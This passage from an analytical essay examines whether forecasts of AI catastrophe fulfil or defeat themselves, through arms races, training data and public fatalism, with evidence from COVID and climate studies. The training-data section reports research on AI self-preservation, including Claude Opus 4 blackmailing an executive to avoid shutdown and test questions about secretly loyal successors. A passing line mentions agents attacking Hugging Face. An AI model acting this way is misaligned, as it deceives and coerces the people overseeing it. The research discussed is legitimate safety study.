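Over many such occasions, forecasts that round to 40%, to the nearest whole percent, would come true 40% of the time. But each forecast would still be wrong, and humanity faces few occasions on which it could go extinct. The forecaster would also be accepting more deaths for the sake of accuracy, since publishing 40% every time would hold the risk at 30%.

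Effort in real societies probably doesn't change this abruptly. Some people would act on a 10% risk and others only on a 60% risk, so total effort would change more gradually and an accurate forecast would be more likely to exist. But if enough people became resigned as the forecast risk rose, even a gradual response could have both a good fixed point and a bad one.

### Rivals who hurry

A forecast can also help cause a disaster without making anyone give up. Merton gave the example of two countries that believe a war between them is "inevitable". Each responds to the other's moves with measures it considers defensive, both build up their weapons, and the expectation of war helps start one. A government that is sure its rivals will build superintelligence may likewise decide that it should build it first.

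Suppose two countries are developing AI, and the government of one scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 10. It gives 10 to both countries going slowly and carefully, 7 to hurrying while the other country goes slowly, 4 to both hurrying, and 0 to going slowly while the other country hurries. If q is the probability that the other country will hurry, going slowly is worth 10(1 − q) on average, and hurrying is worth 7(1 − q) + 4q. Going slowly is better when q is below 3/7, or about 43%.

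If each government thinks the other is 90% likely to hurry, both will hurry and each will think it read the other correctly, even though both would have preferred to go slowly together. If each puts the chance at 10%, both will go slowly, and those forecasts will also seem correct. As with the depositors at Merton's bank, a widely believed forecast can push the governments toward either result.

But this works only if a government prefers joint restraint to winning. A government that scored hurrying alone at 11 would hurry whatever it believed about its rival. The forecast of a race would then be correct, but it wouldn't be causing the race, and a more hopeful forecast wouldn't end it.

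Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, thinks belief in a race drives much of the AI competition between the United States and China. He calls the story of a race to lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling, as his co-author recounts in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. According to that article, China's main AI strategy focuses on getting useful AI into industry and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" toward general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent.

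Some American officials cite the race with China as a reason to hurry. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's claim that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the prophecy fulfills itself only if this talk also changes what China does. The best evidence for this in the Transformer article comes from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the Trump administration published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is how such a prophecy would work, but it is one person's account. In their review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks report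 similar concerns among critics about self-reinforcing militarization.

There are other explanations for the hurry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use China to justify it. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If companies talk about China mainly to win contracts and avoid regulation, they might hurry just as much without the forecast. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) considers the race between companies and the race between superpowers both real and barely controlled. Several Chinese chief executives have also said that they want to build AGI, although they have far less money for it than their American competitors.

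A forecast is most likely to speed up AI development if it predicts that superintelligence is coming soon, that somebody will certainly build it, and that whoever builds it first will rule the world. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China. A government that believed Yudkowsky and Soares, however, would see almost nothing to gain from racing ahead alone, because the winner would die too. *AI 2027* could be read as encouraging a race or as warning against one, since fear of a Chinese rival leads to disaster in its scenario.

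### What AI systems learn from warnings about AI

A forecast could also affect the outcome through AI training data, without influencing any human reader. In pre-training, language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous robots, research papers about deceptive AI, and forecasts of catastrophe. Developers then train the models further to act as helpful assistants. If most of the text about AI in a model's training data describes AI behaving badly, the model might treat bad behavior as normal for an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

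Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reported the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading companies' models have. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with passages about evil nonhuman characters such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's documents described AI systems doing the wrong thing in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems doing the right thing.

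The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one. The bad option usually offered the AI something useful, such as more power or a way to avoid shutdown. In one question, taken from a passage in *AI 2027*, the model had to design its own successor and choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in the questions from articles and podcasts, but not those in the questions from textbooks.

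| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affected the models' answers, but the evidence that warnings do harm is weaker than the headline result makes it look. Adding millions of documents about bad AI raised the rate of bad choices by only six points, to 51%, in situations the documents covered, and not at all in others. A model choosing at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so 51% looks more like chance than a preference for bad behavior. Filtering had a bigger effect, but the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, not just the warnings. The most impressive effect came from adding examples of AI behaving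 well.

The results changed again when Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same assistant training and added an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model originally trained on ordinary text now made bad choices on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to remove. When they instead added the stories about bad AI near the end of the first stage of training, some of the harm remained after the assistant training.

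Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions and did not use the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. But Anthropic has evidence from much larger models. In one test, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude reads a company's email and discovers that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, its researchers had wondered whether their later training was accidentally rewarding such behavior. They now think most of it came from the first stage of training, when the model learned from text, and that later training failed to remove it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as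 blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that the bad behavior came from the earlier stage of training better than it supports the claim that text about evil AI caused it. The researchers ran a smaller version of their later training and found that it hardly reduced the behavior, so the behavior must have been there beforehand. But the internet also contains many accounts of people blackmailing each other and trying to stay alive, and the model could have learned the behavior from those. Anthropic's fix is better evidence that text about AI matters. Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material resembled the test.

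AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already responded to the concern that its scenario might teach AI systems to misbehave. Its 2025 piece, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that later training shapes a model's values much more than reading does. For example, Claude mostly acts like the polite assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. AI Futures also discusses an earlier experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake documents that described it as a habitual cheat. Claude then cheated more on difficult tasks, but even simple further training removed most of the effect. AI Futures expects the greater danger to come from training AI systems to succeed at hard problems, which could teach them to care about success and power regardless of what they have read.

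Anthropic's finding about blackmail counts against part of this argument, since the first stage of training mattered more than AI Futures had supposed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In an experiment with small models in an artificial setting, the more bad examples a model had seen early on, the more widely it misbehaved after researchers trained it to misbehave at one narrow task. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger has also raised the worry that a model that comes to think of itself as a superhuman AI may draw on what people have written about superhuman AI, which is far grimmer than what they have written about chatbots.

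AI Futures is more convincing when it says that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean". Tice and colleagues added about 7.4 million documents about badly behaved AI to move their model by six points, so a single forecast must have a minute effect on AI systems, though it might affect human readers considerably. All the gloomy writing about AI together could matter more, but no author controls that, and asking everyone to stop discussing the danger would be futile and unwise.

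AI Futures suggests that the companies training AI models could leave stories about misaligned AI out of the training data or add many stories about AI that behaves well. Experiments in 2026 indicate that adding stories works better. Like deposit insurance, this would help keep a forecast from fulfilling itself without stopping anyone from publishing it. Tice and colleagues found that it lowered their models' scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average.

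## The argument that fatalistic forecasts defeat their own purpose

In full, the argument that fatalistic forecasts work against their authors' own aim has five steps:

1. Averting an AI catastrophe takes effort from many people.
2. People make that effort only if they think it can work.
3. Fatalistic forecasts weaken their belief that it can work.
4. So publishing fatalistic forecasts makes a catastrophe more likely.
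5. So anyone who wants to avert a catastrophe should not publish them.

The belief in steps 2 and 3 is perceived efficacy, the extent to which people think they or their group can change the outcome. These steps were true by assumption in the invented model where people gave up once the published risk passed 75%. Real critics rarely spell out all five steps, and some of the best-known complaints about AI doom are different arguments.

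### Despair

Two AI researchers came closest to the full argument in 2023. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as writing that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". LeCun thought fear could focus people's energy on finding solutions, but he objected to prophecies that leave people believing there are none. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, sometimes heard from people so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement.

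But Chollet also heard from people who had stopped saving because they expected AI to bring "abundance and bliss". Both groups changed their plans because they expected a very different world, which doesn't show that either had given up on influencing it. Nate Soares doesn't save for retirement either, but he campaigns to stop superintelligence.

LeCun and Chollet were commenting on messages from an online chat run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. One person described six months of panic "to save my family", and another had trouble sleeping and eating. Both were clearly suffering, but they were talking to campaigners, so they are odd examples of people who have stopped trying. LeCun also complained that a small number of "radicals" with rich donors had a major influence on regulators. If he was right on both counts, bleak forecasts make many people passive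 and a few people very active, and the overall effect could raise or lower the risk.

LeCun had a stake in the dispute because Meta was developing AI and faced the regulation these campaigners wanted. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would leave a few companies in control, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is also building AI systems. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that a small proportion of high school students are "kind of depressed" because they have read that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction. Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, found no research on how warnings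 of mass job losses affect these students. Harm to teenagers would be a good reason to talk about AI more carefully, even if it had no effect on the risk of catastrophe.

### Lost investment

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies the chips that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on. On a podcast in January 2026, he complained that pessimistic messages were "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer" (TechSpot). He also granted that the pessimists were saying many "very sensible things" (PC Gamer). In May he added that warnings could backfire by discouraging graduates from software engineering just when the United States needs more engineers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*).

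The example of the engineers concerns forecasts about jobs and has little to do with extinction. If a forecast that programming jobs will vanish causes a shortage of programmers, it does harm, but the shortage also makes the forecast false.

Huang's claim about investment concerns AI safety but not fatalism. Investors who keep their money out of AI for fear of a catastrophe believe that their decision matters, whereas fatalists would have no such reason to hold back, because they think the catastrophe will come whatever they do. Huang is describing people who have become cautious, which is what many people who make bleak forecasts want. If Yudkowsky and Soares scared every investor away from superintelligence, their book would have achieved its purpose.

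Huang could reply that scaring investors away leaves less money for safety research. But investment also pays for more powerful systems. Suppose safety research gets 5% of investment. Losing a billion dollars would then cut $50 million from safety research and $950 million from everything else the companies do. The world would be less safe only if the first cut raised the risk more than the second lowered it.

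Huang has since become more dismissive. In August he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Investment cannot reduce a risk that is already zero, so the harm that worries Huang must be something else. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he names slower adoption of AI and a weaker American competitive position. Those may be real harms, but a forecaster who is trying to prevent extinction could accept them.

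### Obedience

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in *Prophecy* (2026) that predictions are "often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge", as quoted in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). She draws on J. L. Austin, a philosopher who pointed out that people use words to do things besides describe the world, as when an official marries a couple or a parent orders a child to clean a room. In a podcast interview, McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026), she argues that many predictions are "veiled commands". A technology executive who predicts that everyone will soon use his product is really telling people to buy it, and if they do, the prediction comes true.

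Véliz applied this to AI a week after the insiders' warnings of September 2026. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she wrote that believing predictions uncritically "amounts to obeying in advance", a phrase from the historian Timothy Snyder's warnings about authoritarian rule. She suggested that an executive might gain more power by frightening people about what he is building and promising to control it. Véliz has interests of her own, since she had a new book about prediction to sell and advises governments and companies on digital ethics. She wants a different kind of AI, with less surveillance, but doesn't want to stop or slow AI.

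Whether obeying a forecast is harmful depends on the action it implies. In Véliz's own example, "it's going to rain tomorrow" really means "take your umbrella", and people who obey stay dry. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast amounts to a command not to build superintelligence, and obeying it would prevent the predicted disaster. Véliz's criticism works much better against predictions that somebody will certainly build superintelligence, or that AI will inevitably take over most work, because people who accept these predictions may help make them come true.

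Véliz's main historical example is ancient Rome, where astrologers predicted the coming of an emperor. She thinks people who believed them had already given up on the republic. But the republic was faltering when people turned to the astrologers, so its troubles may explain both the predictions and its fall. Véliz also says the prophecy of Augustus's greatness was probably invented after he had achieved it, in which case it can't have helped him rise.

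### How many people have to act?

Step 1 is more plausible for some catastrophes than for others. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people keep their influence by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, which works only when many people do it. By contrast, a handful of companies could agree to stop building more powerful systems even if the public did nothing. A treaty falls in between, because few people negotiate it but governments may need voters' support to sign it.

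Suppose a bleak forecast reaches 100 people who support a treaty. Thirty of them despair and give up the hour a week each had spent campaigning. Two others quit their jobs to work on AI safety for 40 hours a week. Total effort has risen by 50 hours a week, so the forecast may have helped if more skilled work is needed. But if the treaty is put to a referendum and the thirty no longer bother to vote, the forecast has done harm, because the two new researchers still have only one vote each.

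A fatalistic forecast can also do great harm by leading a few influential people to despair, even if it leaves most of the public unmoved. For example, a president's adviser who decides that rivals will never keep to a treaty may stop a negotiation that millions of people would have supported.

### Can people act without much hope?

Step 2 is too strong. People sometimes act because they think it is their duty, or because a small chance of success is worth taking when the stakes are enormous. In her interview with McBrien and colleagues, Véliz says that people with a 1% chance of winning should still fight if it is the right thing to do. She points out that people told campaigners for universal suffrage that they could never succeed, and that many economists thought abolishing slavery was impossible.

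A discouraging forecast can even make people try harder. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz writes that Muhammad Ali's prediction that his 1971 boxing match against Joe Frazier would be "no contest" spurred Frazier to fight harder than ever and win. But a boast from an opponent is easier to defy than a forecast from an expert you trust. We also remember the campaigns that succeeded against the odds and hear much less about people who believed the forecast and gave up.

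Step 2 can have exceptions, as long as most people make less effort as they become less confident that it will help. Experiments can test whether they do.

### Does a high number make effort look useless?

As Ben's forecast showed, a high probability of catastrophe doesn't mean that effort is useless. Effort could even reduce a high risk by more than a low one, because no action can cut a 2% risk by more than two percentage points.

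But readers often see only the probability, and a sensible reader may take a high one as evidence that efforts to reduce the risk don't work. Suppose Dana expects governments to sign a treaty. She thinks the treaty is equally likely to leave the risk at 20% or at 80%, so she estimates the risk at 50%. Then an expert she trusts publishes a forecast of 80%. Dana concludes that the treaty won't help and stops campaigning for it.

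If the expert is Anna, who thinks a treaty would make no difference, Dana has understood her correctly. But if the expert is Ben, who only doubts that governments will sign one, Dana has mistaken his pessimism about politics for pessimism about treaties, and so has given up the work he thinks is most needed.

So a forecast that isn't fatalistic can still lower perceived efficacy. This gives step 3 some support, but Ben could easily avoid the problem by publishing his two conditional forecasts, 90% without a treaty and 20% with one, alongside the 80%.

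### Harmful forecasts can be true

Even if all five steps were right, they wouldn't show that a forecast is false. Apart from any change the forecast itself causes, its accuracy depends on how AI systems will behave and what people can do about them, and readers' despair isn't evidence about either. A forecaster's poor record also doesn't settle whether the forecast is true. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but also warns that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

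In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The two claims need separate evidence. To show that the belief is false, Amodei argues that pessimists mistake a vague theory about power-seeking for proof, and that real AI models have a messier mix of humanlike motives than the theory assumes. That argument might be wrong, but it is about whether AI will kill everyone, and the discouraging effect of predicting doom is not evidence on that question.

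The argument also assumes that effort could avert the catastrophe, which a sincere fatalist denies. If nothing would have worked, a forecast that persuades people to stop trying hasn't made the catastrophe any more likely.

A fatalist who admits to being possibly wrong still has a reason to be careful. Suppose she is 90% sure that nothing would help. She accepts a 10% chance that a serious effort would cut the risk from 80% to 30%, and she thinks her forecast would put a stop to that effort. Publishing it would then raise the risk by

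10% × (80% − 30%) = 5 percentage points

With eight billion people at risk, that is an average of 400 million deaths prevented. If her forecast discouraged just 1% of the effort, and the benefit shrank in proportion, four million more people would die on average, which is a large harm to weigh against the value of telling people what she thinks. The calculation leaves out any good the forecast might do, such as prompting someone to find a solution she missed. But it shows that the argument can persuade a fatalist who still believes her forecast.

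People who don't believe in the danger at all can also make this argument. LeCun has "zero concerns" about extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), so he can't think that bleak forecasts make it much more likely. He can still tell forecasters that they are failing by their own standards. That would be a fair criticism of their strategy, but it wouldn't support his view that the danger is imaginary.

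### Keeping quiet or speaking differently

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 if the forecaster can say the same thing in a less discouraging way. Ben doesn't have to choose between publishing the 80% figure alone and saying nothing. Even Anna, who has no hope for a treaty, could say what else might help. Only a forecaster who thinks nothing would help has to choose between discouraging people and keeping quiet, and few well-known forecasters hold that view.

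Some of the critics seem to accept this. In March 2026 Huang said that "warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). By September his message was "Enough predictions", according to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026), which sounds more like a request to stop forecasting. But Huang's claim that there is no risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is also a prediction.

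Amodei objects mainly to tone. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 the loudest voices on AI risk used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this provoked a backlash and political gridlock. If so, the forecasts failed because people stopped listening, not because they despaired. In the same essay, Amodei still says that humanity "needs to wake up". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei is attacking people for speaking too plainly. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because his company would be among the first affected by any drastic restriction on AI.

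### Reassurance can backfire too

People need to believe that effort is necessary as well as useful. A reassuring forecast can make it seem unnecessary, and then the five steps apply to optimists too. The philosopher Stefan Schubert has remarked that if pessimistic predictions can be self-defeating, optimistic ones can be as well. He thinks people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster, but that relaxing for that reason would be dangerous when so much is at stake.

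Experts have offered false reassurance before. *Don't Worry*, a blog post, describes an article that told readers not to worry about nuclear chain reactions, two years before the Manhattan Project began. The blogger thinks the article honestly summarized what scientists then knew. It evidently didn't stop governments from taking chain reactions seriously, so it is stronger evidence that reassuring experts can be wrong than that their reassurance makes people complacent.

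An optimistic forecast doesn't have to make people complacent. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who keeps trying to score even when forecasters expect Liverpool to win, because he knows they expect it partly because he will try. In the same way, someone who hears that the risk from AI is only 5% should ask whether the forecasters already assumed years of hard work on safety.

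Despair may be harder to correct than complacency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, complacent people had a reason to reconsider, but resigned people could take the attack as confirmation of their view. If so, that is a reason to worry more about fatalistic forecasts than about reassuring ones. But this argument assumes that a smaller disaster will come before the catastrophe, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be no second chance.

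### Who gains if the warnings stop?

Opponents of Huang and LeCun suspect that calling the warnings harmful mainly serves people who profit from avoiding regulation. Huang has a lot to gain, because Nvidia sells more chips if AI companies keep expanding. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he wants governments to rely on existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into political groups that promote AI before the 2026 midterm elections.

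Huang makes the same accusation against AI leaders who talk about doomsday. He thinks they must have "ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026) in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, and he has suggested that some want regulations that would favor their own companies. Véliz tells readers to ask who benefits when people believe a prediction. The philosopher Nigel Warburton, in *When tech bros predict the future, boo loudly*, applies her question to optimists as well, including Huang, who had told students that AI would be good for humanity. Having an interest doesn't make either side wrong about the risk, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than their word.

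The suspicion seems less fair to Cal Newport, a computer scientist who also wants AI companies to stop issuing these warnings. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" rivals exist. He calls such publicity "doom trolling". But he thinks companies that believe their own warnings should immediately stop building the technology and do everything they can to stop their competitors. The worst result would be for companies to take only half of his advice, and stop warning the public while they keep building something they believe could kill everyone. One reader of his blog compared this to the fossil fuel companies, which knew their products posed grave risks and went to great lengths to hide them.

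## Whether bleak messages make people give up

Researchers have tested two steps of this argument using messages about COVID-19, climate change and everyday health risks. The first is that fatalistic messages lower perceived efficacy, and the second is that people make less effort when their perceived efficacy is lower. COVID-19 and climate change are the closer comparisons with AI, because one person's effort against them achieves little unless many others join in.

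### Telling people that a virus is unstoppable

*Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) describes an online experiment with 851 American adults. It took place on March 27, 2020, 11 days into a 15-day US campaign to slow the spread of COVID-19. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read a fatalistic opinion piece, a hopeful one, or nothing.

The two pieces agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether effort would help. Both opened with the same paragraph, which called the virus an invisible killer that would probably kill many hundreds of thousands more people, and both said a vaccine was 18 to 24 months away. The fatalistic piece then called the virus unstoppable, and its writer said he would rather let it run its course. The hopeful piece pointed to China and South Korea as places where social distancing had worked, and said distancing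 would buy time until the vaccine arrived.

Participants then rated how much they agreed with 16 statements about fatalism, such as "I can help to stop the spread of covid-19", and 11 about precautions, such as whether they planned to keep their distance from others.

| Message | Fatalism, compared with no message | Support for precautions, compared with no message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fatalistic | +0.17 | 0.00 |
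| Hopeful | −0.22 | +0.21 |

These numbers are effect sizes (*d*), the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. An effect of 0.17 is small. If you picked at random one person who had read the fatalistic piece and one who had read nothing, the one who had read it would be more fatalistic about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

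The fatalistic piece made people slightly more fatalistic, as critics of AI doom would expect, but it didn't reduce their support for precautions. With about 280 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a drop of up to roughly 0.17. The hopeful piece raised support slightly.

The fatalistic piece might have done more harm in other circumstances. American news already contained plenty of similar messages that month, so one more may have added little. Support for precautions started high, at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and people were reading a stranger's opinion, not a forecast from an expert they trusted.

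### Why a strong correlation doesn't settle it

Hayes and Clerk also found that more fatalistic people supported precautions less. The correlation was −0.78, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. That is unusually strong for psychology. They conclude that fatalism led people to give up on public health rules.

But the influence could run the other way. Somebody who hated staying at home might decide it was pointless, and Hayes and Clerk cite other research suggesting that people sometimes want to feel helpless because it justifies doing nothing. Political loyalties could have affected both answers. The two questionnaires also overlap. One fatalism statement is "Social distancing is NOT a good way to fight covid-19", and anyone who agrees with it is unlikely to plan to do much of it.

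The experiment provides a check on the correlation. If fatalism caused all of the lower support, raising fatalism by 0.17 should have reduced support by about

0.78 × 0.17 = 0.13

The message didn't change overall support for precautions. Hayes and Clerk think this is because it reduced support by 0.13 by making some people more fatalistic, and increased it by the same amount by provoking others into defiance. They estimated the first effect by combining the message's effect on fatalism with the association between fatalism and support, which is valid only if that association is causal. Even then, the margin of error just includes zero. People do sometimes defy discouraging messages, but none of the personality traits Hayes and Clerk measured predicted who would. A simpler explanation is that making people slightly more fatalistic had little effect on what they were willing to do.

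Studies in other countries found different correlations. Wang (2024), in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, surveyed 910 people in China in 2022 and found that fatalists supported the government's strict zero-COVID policy more than other people did, though Wang had expected them to oppose it. Wang measured a slightly different belief, that catching the disease and dying of it are hard to avoid. Someone can believe this about their own life and still want the government to act.

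Bachem, Tsur and colleagues (2020), in *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, found that Swiss people who were more afraid of COVID-19 were less fatalistic, and found no such link among Israelis. Neither result fits well with the idea that frightening people makes them resigned. But the Swiss result could also mean that resigned people have stopped being afraid, in which case trying to move them through fear would be less likely to work.

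### When a higher risk makes effort less useful

Wang also describes research by Akesson and colleagues (2022), who reported that people who thought COVID-19 was more infectious were less willing to take precautions. This could be rational. Suppose you will be exposed to the virus ten times, and a mask halves your chance of catching it each time.

| Chance of infection per meeting, without a mask | Overall risk without a mask | Overall risk with a mask | Effect of the mask |
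| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 10% | 9 points |
| 60% | More than 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

(The effects come from the unrounded risks.) The mask works equally well against each exposure to either virus, but if the virus is very infectious, you will probably catch it from somebody anyway. So a person who hears that the danger is greater can reasonably conclude that their own precautions matter less.

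Something similar could happen with AI. If a dozen companies were each likely to build a fatal system, making one of them safer would reduce the overall risk only a little, but a treaty covering all of them could still reduce it a lot. A forecaster who says only that the risk is very high may lead readers to give up on the smaller measure without telling them about the larger one.

People's actual behavior during the pandemic is harder to establish. *COVID-19* (2020), an early study of 903 municipalities, found that the virus spread more slowly in places that already had larger outbreaks, which it presents as strong evidence that people near an outbreak became more careful rather than more fatalistic. But outbreak size accounted for only about 5% of the differences in how fast the virus spread, and stricter local rules or growing immunity could also have slowed it.

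### Doom and gloom about the climate

A much larger experiment tested a bleak message about climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly gave each person one of eleven messages or writing exercises, or a literary passage for comparison. One of the eleven presented scientific facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style taken from news and other media. It described how bad the damage would be but didn't address whether anyone could prevent it.

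Vlasceanu and colleagues then measured four things:

- **Belief in climate change.** Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for improvement. The most successful of the eleven messages raised it by only 2.3 points, and that message was about the effects of climate change close to home.
- **Support for climate policies.** The gloomy message did not lower support on average. It did lower it among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 out of 100.
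- **Willingness to share information on social media.** The gloomy message increased this by 12.1%, more than any other.
- **Effort.** Participants could work through up to eight pages of numbers, picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page. People who had seen the gloomy message completed fewer pages.

The last two results look like good evidence for the critics, because people became more willing to spread the bad news and less willing to do any work. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile against such an enormous problem.

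But three other messages also appeared to reduce tree planting, and at least two of them weren't gloomy. One invited people to "join in" with fellow citizens who were cutting their emissions, and another asked them to write to a child about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. The messages that appeared to reduce tree planting also took the longest to complete, so people may simply have had less time or patience left for the number task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, but five of the other messages appeared to increase tree planting. The results therefore don't show that despair made people plant fewer trees.

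Even if people did decide that planting trees was futile, they might have been right. Somebody who stops planting trees and starts campaigning for a carbon tax hasn't given up. But the experiment offered only one kind of work, so it can't distinguish that person from someone who has lost all hope.

In every group in the experiment, people who were willing to share information planted more trees than people who weren't. Yet the gloomy message increased sharing and reduced tree planting, so predicting the message's effects from this correlation would also have been a mistake.

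One of the more hopeful messages described protests that had changed climate policy and the recovery of the ozone layer. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) separately analyzed data from 60 of the countries in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*. They found that this message raised belief and policy support among both liberals and conservatives. This is evidence that people support a policy more when they have seen collective action succeed. However, the message didn't increase tree planting, even when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time.

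In the raw results, none of the eleven messages led people to plant more trees than the comparison text did. So the evidence here that hope changes what people do is about as weak as the evidence that gloom does.

Experts were also poor at predicting the effects of these messages. In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted the results for American participants. The academics did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. Confident claims about how the public will react to AI warnings therefore deserve some suspicion, whether they come from people who issue the warnings or people who want the warnings to stop.

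Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 other approaches on 7,624 American adults. Some participants imagined a bad future resulting from doing nothing, and others imagined a good one resulting from taking action. Sinclair and colleagues report that some approaches encouraged both sharing and action without backfiring. But they measured action by asking people what they intended to do, and stating an intention takes less effort than a task such as sorting numbers.

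### Fear works better with a remedy

In health research, a fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into doing something. According to one influential theory, the extended parallel process model, frightened people who think they can deal with a danger will try to do so. Those who think they can't will try to get rid of the fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject.

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) pooled the six experiments they could find that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the response and measured people's behavior. A stronger threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (effect size 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behavior only when the threat was high (effect size 0.71). This is the most direct support for the claim that people need to believe effort will work, but it rests on only six experiments.

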